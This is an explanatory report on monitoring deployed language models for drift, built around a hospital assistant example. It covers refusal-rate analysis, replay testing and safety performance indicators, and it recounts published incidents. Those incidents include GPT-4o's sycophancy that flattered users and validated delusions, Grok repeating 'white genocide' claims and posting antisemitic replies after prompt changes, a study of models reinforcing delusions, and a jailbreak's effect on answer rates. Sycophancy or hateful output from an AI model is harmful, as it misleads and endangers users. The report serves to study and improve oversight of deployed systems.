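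Even counting refusals requires deciding what a refusal is. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used the logs of 15 deployed models to study how refusals affect whether users keep chatting. An AI judge labelled the answers for about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations and agreed with a second judge 89% of the time. When only 2% of answers are refusals, 11% disagreement could hide a doubling of the refusal rate, so the hospital should keep the same judge throughout.

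The scored sample is the only signal in the table that measures wrong answers directly, but it takes a lot of reading. If clinicians check 200 medication answers a week and the error rate is 0.8%, as in finding B, they would find three or more errors in 22% of weeks by chance. If the error rate doubled, they would do so in 62% of weeks. One week with three or more errors is therefore weak evidence that the error rate has risen. The clinicians would need five weeks to read as many answers as the testers checked for finding B.

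An AI judge could score far more conversations. *MOSS* (2026), a system for monitoring search and recommendation tools, records the judge's identity, the average score and the share of alerts after every run to help detect drift in the judge's scoring.

### When refusals double in a week

Suppose the assistant normally refuses 40 of 2,000 messages a week, and last week it refused 80. The model may have become more cautious, or patients may have started to ask riskier questions. Both explanations fit the total:

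| Type of message | Normal week | If the patients changed | If the system changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 900 | 0 of 1,100 |
| Medicines | 20 of 800 (2.5%) | 20 of 800 (2.5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Overdoses and controlled drugs | 20 of 100 (20%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Total | 40 of 2,000 (2%) | 80 of 2,000 (4%) | 80 of 2,000 (4%) |

If the patients changed, three times as many people ask about overdoses, perhaps because of a news story, but the assistant treats each type of message as before. If the system changed, the mix of messages is the same, but refusal rates for two types have doubled.

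The hospital should first check how many patients received the 80 refusals. If they were all different people, the jump is too large to be explained by chance, but a few frustrated patients could produce it by resending the same message. In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, Kireyev found that 78% of the messages users wrote after a refusal repeated the request or pushed harder. Accounting for repeat users made the margin of error on that model's result more than six times as wide.

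A breakdown by type can still mislead, because requests can become riskier within a type. Patients who used to ask what to do after a double dose might start asking how large a dose is dangerous. The hospital can test the system by rerunning its fixed probes. If the results match those from March, the system probably treats those requests as it did before. If the probes do not cover the topic behind the rise, however, the results cannot show whether the system now handles that topic differently.

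A more direct test is to send old and new requests to the same system. Let $R(s,u)$ be the refusal rate when the system of week $s$ answers the requests of week $u$. The logs give $R(1,1) = 2\%$ for the normal week and $R(2,2) = 4\%$ for the unusual one. Sending the normal week's requests to the current system gives $R(2,1)$, which splits the rise into two parts:

$$R(2,2) - R(1,1) = \underbrace{[R(2,2) - R(2,1)]}_{\text{changed requests}} + \underbrace{[R(2,1) - R(1,1)]}_{\text{changed system}}$$

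If the current system refuses 2% of the old requests, changes in patients' requests explain the whole rise in refusals from 2% to 4%. If it refuses 4% of them, changes in the system explain the whole rise, and at 3%, each explains one percentage point.

The hospital also needs to check that the replay resembles the live service. It can do this by replaying the requests from the unusual week, which should again produce a refusal rate of about 4%. A very different rate would suggest a fault in the replay, such as missing conversation history.

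Williams and colleagues made the same comparisons on ChatGPT. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own period of use and from GPT-5.2's, so any difference between the two sets of replies came from the conversations. They then compared the first set of replies with GPT-5.4's live replies to find faults in the replay. Without those faults, the worst forecasting error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

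Replay is harder when the model uses tools. The hospital would have to disconnect the alert function first, or an old message about chest pain would summon a nurse. Another model can then simulate the tool's response. The OpenAI team tried this on its employees' coding sessions and asked an AI judge to pick the real session from each pair. With a basic simulator, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator could also use the original conversation, the code files, past tool results and read-only network access. A hospital would need similar records of its own tools.

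A rise like the hospital's has occurred in real traffic. Kireyev examined 36,410 WildChat conversations with one dated version of GPT-4 Turbo. WildChat is a public collection of conversations with a free chatbot whose users agreed to publication. The sample contained only prompts that a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky. Refusals rose from 8.4% in November 2023 to 25.4% in March 2024. Once the analysis included each prompt's content and risk score, adding the date barely improved its predictions of which prompts the model would refuse. This suggests that the prompts changed rather than the model. It is weaker evidence than a replay, because if an unannounced change to the system had coincided with the change in prompts, the analysis could have attributed part of its effect to the prompts.

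### Measuring a change in users

The hospital can also measure the change in its patients directly. A simple measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

In the normal week, 55% of messages were about appointments, 40% about medicines and 5% about overdoses and controlled drugs. In the week when the patients changed, the shares were 45%, 40% and 15%. The distance between the two weeks is half the sum of the differences (10 + 0 + 10), or 10 percentage points. This is the share of messages that would have to change type to turn one week's mix into the other's.

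*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) applies such distances to a model's answers and allows comparison with either the previous period or the original baseline. As with practical drift, the hospital needs the original baseline. If it compared each week only with the week before, a shift of one point a week could pass unnoticed and reach about 30 points by October.

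It should also compare its traffic with the testers' messages, which were all in English. If 6% of real messages are in Polish, the distance between the test messages and the real ones is at least 6 percentage points on language alone.

Every such measure depends on how the hospital groups the messages. If the classifier puts "Can I take two more?" under medicines instead of overdoses, the hospital can miss the shift it is looking for. Grouping by age is easier because the hospital has each patient's date of birth, but the recorded age is wrong when a teenager writes from a parent's account.

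A large shift in prompts can be harmless, such as hundreds of questions about appointments during a flu outbreak, while a small one, such as 1% of messages coming from fourteen-year-olds, could matter much more. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) reports that shifts can hurt performance, based on training 81 models and testing them in 192 settings where prompts differed by date, user group or region. Even moderate shifts were associated with performance losses averaging 73%. The paper describes the problem as most serious for specialised models built for a narrow group of users, so a large general model might lose less.

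### How well the signals track harm

Few people have tested whether signals like these find real problems. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, including academic papers, preprints and vendors' websites. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 had one done offline or under controlled conditions, and nine had one done in live use. The evidence is especially thin for generative AI, where 33 of the 50 sources were websites for tools. Some vendors report monitoring billions of predictions, but heavy use does not show that a tool detects faults.

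OpenAI has published one of the few measurements of how well a proxy signal tracks violations. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used AI judges to look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. The model was about twice as likely to break the company's rules for model behaviour in these conversations as in others. In one, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and the model, without checking what the user meant, wrote code that deleted whole rows. The error was discovered only because the user complained.

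A proxy that doubles the odds of finding a problem can still miss most problems. If the mood worsens in 10% of conversations and violations are twice as common there, those conversations contain only 18% of all violations, and a team that reads nothing else will miss the other 82%. OpenAI's judges found some problems that users apparently had not noticed, but they searched for them in conversations that had already gone badly.

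Complaints have a similar weakness. Participants in workshops at NIST, the US standards agency, warned that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Other users leave without saying anything. For about half of the models that Kireyev could measure precisely, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. If the hospital's assistant began to refuse ordinary questions, many patients might give up instead of reporting it.

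The measured rate of bad answers can change even when no new model is released. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million conversations. The typical variation in a rate while one model was in use was larger than the typical change between successive models, although the biggest changes came with new models. OpenAI also adjusted system prompts during these periods, so not all of the variation came from users. For GPT-5.4, the team's forecasts from replayed conversations were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. But the forecasts had a smaller error than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

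NIST's workshops, held in 2025, drew about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, combined what the participants said with a review of 87 papers. The report, also known as NIST AI 800-4, divides monitoring into six categories:

- Functionality: whether the system still works as intended.
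- Operational: whether the service stays reliable.
- Human factors: how people interact with the system and how good its outputs are.
- Security: attacks and misuse.
- Compliance: whether the system follows laws and standards.
- Large-scale impacts: effects on people and society more widely.

Participants described a lack of agreed baselines and thresholds, trusted standards for monitoring methods, and reliable correct answers for checking a system's output. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which may mean that researchers have neglected them, according to the report. For the hospital, these factors include whether patients understand the assistant's advice and whether children are using it. The workshops collected opinions, so they cannot show how many organisations monitor their systems or how well.

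### Late and missing answers

To know whether an answer was wrong, the hospital needs ground truth, a trustworthy record of the right answer or of what happened to the patient. This record may arrive weeks later or never. A patient whose heart attack the assistant missed might go to a different hospital. If a pharmacist corrects a wrong dose before the patient takes it, the error causes no harm and may leave no record. Fifteen of the sources Naveed and colleagues reviewed report missing ground truth as a problem, and eight offer methods that address part of it.

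Late complaints also make recent weeks look better than they were. If half of all complaints arrive more than a month after the conversation, last week's total will be too low. The hospital should file each complaint under the date of the conversation and compare weeks after equal waiting times, for example by counting only complaints that arrive within 30 days.

A change of standard, such as a lower maximum dose, may not show up in the traffic. Engineers call this kind of change concept drift, and only two of the 94 sources in the review monitored it. The hospital would do better to subscribe to the regulator's notices.

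Naveed and colleagues recommend checking a sample of cases against what actually happened, once that is known, including cases that triggered no signal. The hospital could take 100 conversations that ended in a hand-off and 100 that did not, then look up each patient's later admissions. The second group would show how many emergencies the assistant had missed, which can't be learned from counting hand-offs. Missed emergencies should be rare, so the hospital might have to check many more than 100 conversations without a hand-off.

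Detecting rare failures takes far more traffic than one hospital has. At a rate of 39 hateful replies per 100,000, a service that answers 2,000 messages a week would produce fewer than one a week. OpenAI's audit of about 700,000 sampled replies could only rule out new kinds of misbehaviour that occurred more than about three times per 100,000. Even that limit assumes the audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times.

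### Privacy and access

Most of these signals require someone to process private conversations, and the rules about who may do so affect the results. Williams and colleagues left out conversations from people who had opted out, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise and the API. A hospital that builds on the API therefore cannot assume the published rates apply to its patients. People who opt out may also ask about different things from those who don't.

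Removing names does not always make a record anonymous. If only one fourteen-year-old wrote in Polish last week, a chart with a separate bar for that group describes one child. Rao and colleagues quote the developers of Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use its models, on the trade-off between privacy and detail. The hospital could publish broad totals and let a small clinical team read the sampled conversations. However, the smallest groups would then be the hardest to monitor, and these are the groups the certificate's tests were least likely to cover.

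The provider, the hospital and an outside auditor each have different parts of the evidence:

| | Can usually observe | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Its own updates, routing and filter logs, and patterns across many customers | Patients' ages and what happened to them |
| Hospital | Messages, tool calls, hand-offs, complaints and medical records | The provider's unannounced changes |
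| Outside auditor | Public documents and the answers to its own probes | Real conversations and outcomes, unless somebody shares them |

If refusals double one day, the provider may know that it changed a filter that morning, and the hospital knows which patients got refusals, but neither can easily explain the rise alone. Participants in NIST's workshops called this information asymmetry and could not say what suppliers and customers should share, or when. Privacy commitments to other customers may prevent a provider from sharing logs. The hospital's contract could at least require the provider to give the date of every change that affects the service, which would reveal nothing about anyone's conversations.

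Auditors have the least access to real conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that AI companies usually cannot share private ones with outside researchers, so often only the company that built a model can see the best evidence. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat, a public set of conversations, as a substitute by having three GPT-5 models write new final replies in 100,000 of them. The resulting estimates of real misbehaviour rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. The WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

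Public conversations can help an auditor compare models, but those in WildChat date from 2023 and 2024 and come from users of a free chatbot, not hospital patients. An auditor would need the hospital's own records to check whether its assistant still passes emergencies to a nurse in real use. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the workshop findings, lists the relationship between monitoring and auditing among the open questions.

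## Documented cases of drift and what revealed them

A few companies have published detailed accounts of changes that made their deployed models worse. These cases can be used to compare how well identity checks, repeated tests and signals from real use detect real drift. The accounts explain what changed and how the company found out, but they seldom discuss what other monitoring would have found. Every judgement below about which signal could have given an earlier warning is therefore an inference.

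### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the weights of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traces the fault to training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new reward probably made the problem worse.

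Before the launch, OpenAI's automated test results generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the new model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. It launched the update because a small group of users in a trial seemed to like the model.

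The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model had supported even delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI had not announced the update prominently because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it included too little about them in its release notes.

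Running the same sycophancy probes on the old and new versions before launch would probably have caught the problem. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so it had a standard to test against. An identity check would have given OpenAI no new information, because it knew it had replaced the weights. Thumbs-up ratings could even have risen, because the preference for agreeable answers that distorted the training could also have distorted the ratings.

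The hospital's certificate has the same gap, because none of the hospital's four findings would reveal that the assistant had become sycophantic. A sycophantic assistant might praise a patient's decision to stop taking her blood pressure tablets because she feels better. It could still refuse 388 of the 400 harmful requests, get the doses right and pass every emergency to a nurse.

### Faults in the servers

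In August and September 2025, three infrastructure faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the dates and causes:

| Fault | Began | Effect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | From 4 September, and on all platforms by 18 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious errors | 2 September |
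| Compiler bug | 25–26 August | The software that picks tokens sometimes dropped the most probable one | 4–12 September, depending on the model |

The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the fault much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. For customers who used Sonnet 4 through Amazon, the share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18%.

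Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the routing fault began. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but its engineers did not immediately connect the increase with a change made that day. Anthropic had published a short notice about the faults by 9 September, when Willison (2025) quoted it. This was up to five weeks after the first fault began.

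Anthropic had been running benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and it normally released changes to a small group first. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer may record no failure. The compiler bug also appeared or disappeared depending on the batch size and whether debugging tools were switched on. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had encountered the faults.

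A fault that affects few requests has little effect on the average success rate. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers and all of them fail, the rate falls by at most 0.8 points. The hospital's test of 400 requests can reliably detect only a fall of about 3.4 points or more. Even if 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, the test would reliably detect the fault only if the success rate there was at least about 21 points lower than on the correct servers. Identity tests can also miss rare faults. The border input method sends 15 short requests per check, so with 0.8% of requests misrouted, it would have had an 11% chance of reaching a wrong server, and one odd answer would look like noise.

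Anthropic could probably have found the routing fault sooner by testing each group of servers separately, because the gap in quality between good and bad servers does not shrink when few requests reach the bad ones. Customers could not have run this test. The corrupted output should have been easy to find in real traffic, since very few answers to English questions ought to contain Thai characters. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

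### Changes in the product around the model

Anthropic's users reported another decline the following spring. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The changes did not affect the API.

| Change | In effect | What users noticed or tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March – 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
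| Earlier reasoning deleted from sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March – 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| New instruction in the system prompt to write less | 16–20 April | Worse code, with a 3% drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort and explained the change in a message inside the product. Long reasoning had sometimes made the tool appear to freeze, and internal tests had found that medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks. Customers disagreed with the trade-off, and Anthropic reversed the change after 34 days.

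A bug caused the lost reasoning. When a user returned to an idle session, the software was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so the model continued working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments, one of which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, made it hard to reproduce. When Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the faulty code and the surrounding code, the reviewer found the bug when running on Claude Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6.

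The instruction to write less had shown no sign of harm in several weeks of testing. Anthropic discovered its effect while investigating the complaints, when it removed lines from the prompt to measure what each one did and ran a broader set of evaluations.

In all three cases, users' reports led Anthropic to the problem. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) covered the complaints on 14 April, nine days before the company's explanation. When the article appeared, Anthropic had already reversed two of the changes and had not yet made the third.

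An identity check on the API would have found nothing, because the API had not changed. A nightly comparison of settings, like the one proposed for the hospital, would have recorded the new reasoning level and the new prompt on the day they took effect, provided the person running it could read both. The lost reasoning would probably have shown up first in costs, because deleting text from a session stopped the servers from reusing work stored from earlier turns. Anthropic believes this is why some users hit their usage limits unexpectedly early. A monitor that tracked this reuse in sessions resumed after an hour should have shown a sharp fall soon after 26 March. A repeated test would have missed the bug unless it included an hour's pause, so the hospital's single-message tests would not have caught it.

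### Grok's system prompt

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which X's users got a version of Grok with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two on employees and one on a bad update. The February change made Grok disregard sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

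At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed Grok's prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Grok's replies on X are public, so people noticed quickly and shared screenshots. The behaviour stopped within a few hours, and somebody deleted many of the replies. xAI took more than a day to answer reporters' questions. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, it called the change unauthorised and acknowledged that it had bypassed code review.

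xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. In the statement quoted by Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update on the night of 7 July that had brought back old instructions. Staff saw bad replies the next morning, but the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. By testing the instructions separately, engineers identified the lines responsible. One told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to repeat the hatred in hateful threads.

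Grok's published prompt gave a partial warning. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Users who read the new prompt were already accusing Grok of shifting to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*). But xAI attributed the antisemitic posts to other lines, which had entered through a separate piece of code. If the published prompt left those lines out, nobody could have found them by reading it. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), members of Congress asked which of the checks promised in May xAI had introduced.

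Almost any fixed probe sent through X would probably have exposed the May change within minutes, because the change affected answers to unrelated questions. A hate-speech classifier on Grok's outgoing posts, with somebody on duty to act on its alerts, would have been the best way to detect the July change. An identity check on xAI's API could have missed both changes, because the altered instructions were those used by the bot on X.

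A slower change also appeared when The New York Times put the same questions to Grok as xAI revised the prompt. The Decoder reports that by 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right. The shift was greatest on government and the economy, while answers on subjects such as abortion still leaned left. Individual answers can look like ordinary opinions, so complaints alone would have been a poor way to measure the trend.

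### One service at two dates

Researchers can also look for drift without waiting for an incident. In the best-known study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks, including deciding whether a number was prime. On a set of 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the June version of GPT-4 no longer wrote any and called nearly every number composite. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

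Critics argued that the models' habits had changed but their ability had not. The first version of the study used only primes and found that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. For AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the critics added 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 had almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. Even when the March version listed the divisors to try, it did not do the divisions. In their view, neither version could test for primes, and the study had measured a change in the default guess.

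The choice of composite numbers probably explains why the revised figure of 84% seems to contradict the critics. Always guessing "prime" would score only 50% on a balanced test. However, the critics excluded numbers with small factors, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000. About two thirds of the composites in that range are divisible by 2 or 5, which is obvious from the last digit. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, it needed to get only about 70% of the composites right to reach 84%. It could have come close to that by checking last digits and otherwise guessing "prime".

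A change in formatting can matter as much to a customer as a loss of ability. In the same study, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had added formatting marks around its code, and 70% of its programs worked once the researchers removed them. A similar change to the hospital assistant's tool calls could break the nurse alert.

GPT-4's safety results improved between March and June, as the share of 100 sensitive questions it answered directly fell from 21% to 5%. With a popular jailbreak added, the share fell from 78% to 31%.

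Chen and colleagues also measured noise by asking each version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice. The March version changed 2.8% of its answers and the June version changed 7.0%, while 27% of answers differed between the two versions. Kaplan describes this as the closest published counterpart to a null test, but adds that neither this study nor later ones like it report the smallest change they could detect.

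The two GPT-4 versions had separate snapshot names. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found a reversal under a single alias, gpt-5-chat-latest, which OpenAI pointed to the GPT-5 snapshot then used in ChatGPT. They tested whether the model would reinforce a user's delusions. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who began with one of 14 prompts, such as one about a vaccine conspiracy or signs of mania, and continued for 20 turns. A dated snapshot of GPT-5 graded each reply for four good behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and four bad ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

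The researchers ran these conversations in early October 2025. They compared the results with those from mid-August, when the original benchmark, SpiralBench, tested the same alias with the same 14 prompts. In August, bad behaviours outweighed good ones by about ten to one. In October, good behaviours outweighed bad ones by a margin of the same order of magnitude. GPT-4o's results were roughly the same on both dates, so a change in the testing method probably doesn't explain the reversal.

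The direction of the change is better supported than its size. Each date had only 14 conversations per model, and the comparison relies on an AI judge. Two research assistants also graded the October conversations, and their average scores were 5.05 for good behaviours and 1.95 for bad ones, a much smaller ratio than ten to one. The study does not identify the cause, but the most likely one is that OpenAI pointed the alias to a new snapshot. A daily identity check could have dated such a switch to within a day or so.

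Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's replies suggested outside help about 40 times as often on ChatGPT's website as through the API, although OpenAI's documentation described the API version as the model used in ChatGPT.

### What the cases share

Most of the changes began as attempts to improve the service. OpenAI wanted to make better use of feedback, and Anthropic wanted shorter waits and lower costs. The February and May changes to Grok are the exceptions, if xAI's explanations are right.

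OpenAI and Anthropic both had extensive tests, but these missed problems for different reasons, so no single remedy would have worked in every case. OpenAI needed to test a behaviour it had not been checking. Anthropic needed separate results for each group of servers to find the routing fault, and tests that simulated a user returning from a break to find the lost reasoning.

How long a fault lasted depended largely on how obvious it was. Grok's outbursts lasted hours, GPT-4o's sycophancy lasted a few days, and some of Claude's faults lasted weeks. How obvious a fault is, though, is a poor guide to how dangerous it is to a patient, because a wrong dose can look as plausible as a correct one.

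In both accounts, Anthropic documented a loss of quality but did not report whether the faults changed how often Claude refused harmful requests. The effect of that loss on a safety finding like A is unknown.

### The selection problem

This section can include only cases of drift that people noticed, traced, and published. These tend to be conspicuous faults in popular products, at companies that chose or were pressed to explain themselves, so they cannot show how often drift happens.

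Developers often give little public explanation for changes in their models' behavior. In August 2026 Grok sent users gibberish, mainly on a web version called Grok Lite. The OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, records that xAI acknowledged a temporary bug and resolved it, but gives no cause. Anthropic said that it does not usually share as much technical detail as it did in its 2025 postmortem. Most of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected on commercial endpoints have no public explanation.

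Selection bias also makes users' complaints look more effective than they may be. When an internal test catches a bad update before release, users never see the fault and the company has little reason to write about it. The failures that become public are mainly those that internal tests missed, so users will seem to be the best detectors even if the tests catch most problems. The public record also omits drift that neither tests nor users notice.

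Companies that disclose more can look less reliable. Anthropic supplied two of the fullest accounts in this section, while some of the hosts that Chauvin and colleagues questioned never replied. A hospital that chose its supplier by counting published incidents could favour the one that discloses least.

The hospital is also less likely than these companies to learn of a fault from its users. A routing fault affecting 0.8% of requests would reach about 16 of the hospital's 2,000 weekly messages. Claude Code's users are mostly programmers, who can often see when code fails and can compare experiences online, while patients usually have no second answer to compare with theirs.

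## Linking each signal to a validation finding

Suppose the hospital now runs identity checks, repeats its safety tests and counts events in real use. Its dashboard shows that last week refusals rose by 10%, hand-offs to nurses fell by 15% and the average answer became 20% shorter. Nobody can tell from these numbers whether the assistant's dose advice is still reliable, because nobody has worked out which of them would change if finding B became false.

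Collecting more metrics would not necessarily help. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) reports that NASA's Space Shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month just before it lost the shuttle Columbia, and that none of them helped to predict the accident. Leveson recommends starting from the assumptions that make a system safe and tracing every indicator to at least one of them. For the hospital, those assumptions are its findings and the conditions attached to them.

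### Metrics, thresholds and claims

Safety engineers often write a safety case as a tree of claims. In an example from Koopman (2021), the claim that an automated vehicle avoids pedestrians rests on three smaller claims: the vehicle detects pedestrians, steers around those it detects, and stops if it can't steer around them. Each smaller claim has its own evidence, so a monitor attached to one of them shows which part of the argument is in doubt. A rise in missed pedestrians would cast doubt on the evidence for detection but not on the brake tests.

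A metric attached to a claim in this way can serve as a safety performance indicator. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires such indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines one as a measured quantity with a threshold for judging whether a particular claim in the safety case still holds.

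A number qualifies as a safety indicator only if it has a threshold and is linked to a claim in the safety case. A camera's 1% miss rate for pedestrians can't be judged without a threshold, because the danger depends on how many of those pedestrians the other sensors catch. Passengers like a car that corners smoothly, but smooth cornering is only a measure of performance unless the safety case relies on it. The same is probably true of average answer length on the hospital's dashboard.

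Denney and Pai add a third part, the exposure, which is the period or number of uses over which the operator counts. In their limit on runway departures for a self-taxiing aircraft, the exposure is a million taxi operations. Koopman and Kane use a budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres to show why exposure matters. An incident in one car might be the one the budget allows or the start of a trend, and the operator can tell which only from the record of the whole fleet.

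*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains two further requirements of UL 4600. An operator must track both lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, such as collisions, and leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, which can give a warning before anyone is hurt. The operator must also record which configuration each measurement came from. This is especially useful for a language model, because a month's refusal count that spans an update mixes the behaviour of two systems.

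### From a measurement to a revised risk

Denney and Pai call their version of this structure a safety measurement basis. It contains the quantities an operator can observe directly, the metrics calculated from them, the indicators that compare those metrics with limits, and a link from each indicator to the part of the safety case it supports. That part can be a claim, an assumption, a piece of evidence or a barrier (a safeguard against a particular accident).

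Their self-taxiing aircraft shows how the links work. One barrier switches off the camera-based neural network when it can no longer follow the runway's centre line. The barrier worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, so its estimated reliability at deployment is 75%. The indicator for this barrier allows at most 2 failures in 10 taxi operations at dusk on a wet runway.

After deployment, the operator lets the aircraft stray further before the network switches off. The barrier then fails 4 times in 10 operations by the original definition of a failure. Denney and Pai insist on keeping that definition, because changing it to match the new operating rule would hide the rule's effect. Leveson describes this happening at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, where somebody turned off the refrigeration unit for a toxic chemical and raised the threshold of the temperature alarm to match. The plant therefore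 had no early warning of rising temperatures before the 1984 disaster.

To revise the barrier's reliability, Denney and Pai add the new results to the old ones:

$$\frac{24 + 6}{32 + 10} = 71.4\%$$

The four failures also mean that the runway markings were obscured at least four times, which raises the estimated chance of obscured markings from 5% to 6.7% per operation. A model of the whole chain of events uses both revised figures to update the estimated chance of the accident.

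| State of the system | Estimated departures from the runway per 100,000 operations | Compared with the approved level |
|---|---|---|
| As approved | 1.6 | 1 |
| Network switches off later | 2.4 | 1.49 times |
| Emergency braking also starts later | 24 | 15 times |

The increase in the second row leaves the accident in the same official risk category, so an operator who looked only at categories would see no change. The risk in the third row is above the acceptable limit, even if no aircraft has yet left the runway. The hospital has no comparable model of how a missed emergency or a wrong dose leads to harm, so it can copy the links more easily than the final estimate.

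The figures are illustrative, and the indicator in the example is a poor alarm. A barrier that still worked 75% of the time would fail more than twice in 47% of sets of ten operations. The link directs the operator to the right barrier, but ten operations are too few to show that the barrier has worsened.

Pooling old and new results also assumes that they describe the same system. If the hospital pooled March's 388 refusals with October's 376, it would get a refusal rate of 95.5%. But if the supplier replaced the model in July, the March results describe a different model, and October's 94% is the better estimate. The hospital should pool results only when its records and identity checks show no sign of a change.

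Denney and Pai also outline a formal test of whether a set of indicators matches a safety case. Let $F$ be the operation that lists the indicators in an argument, and $G$ the operation that builds a bare argument from a set of indicators. They require

$$G;F = I \qquad \text{and} \qquad F;G \le I$$

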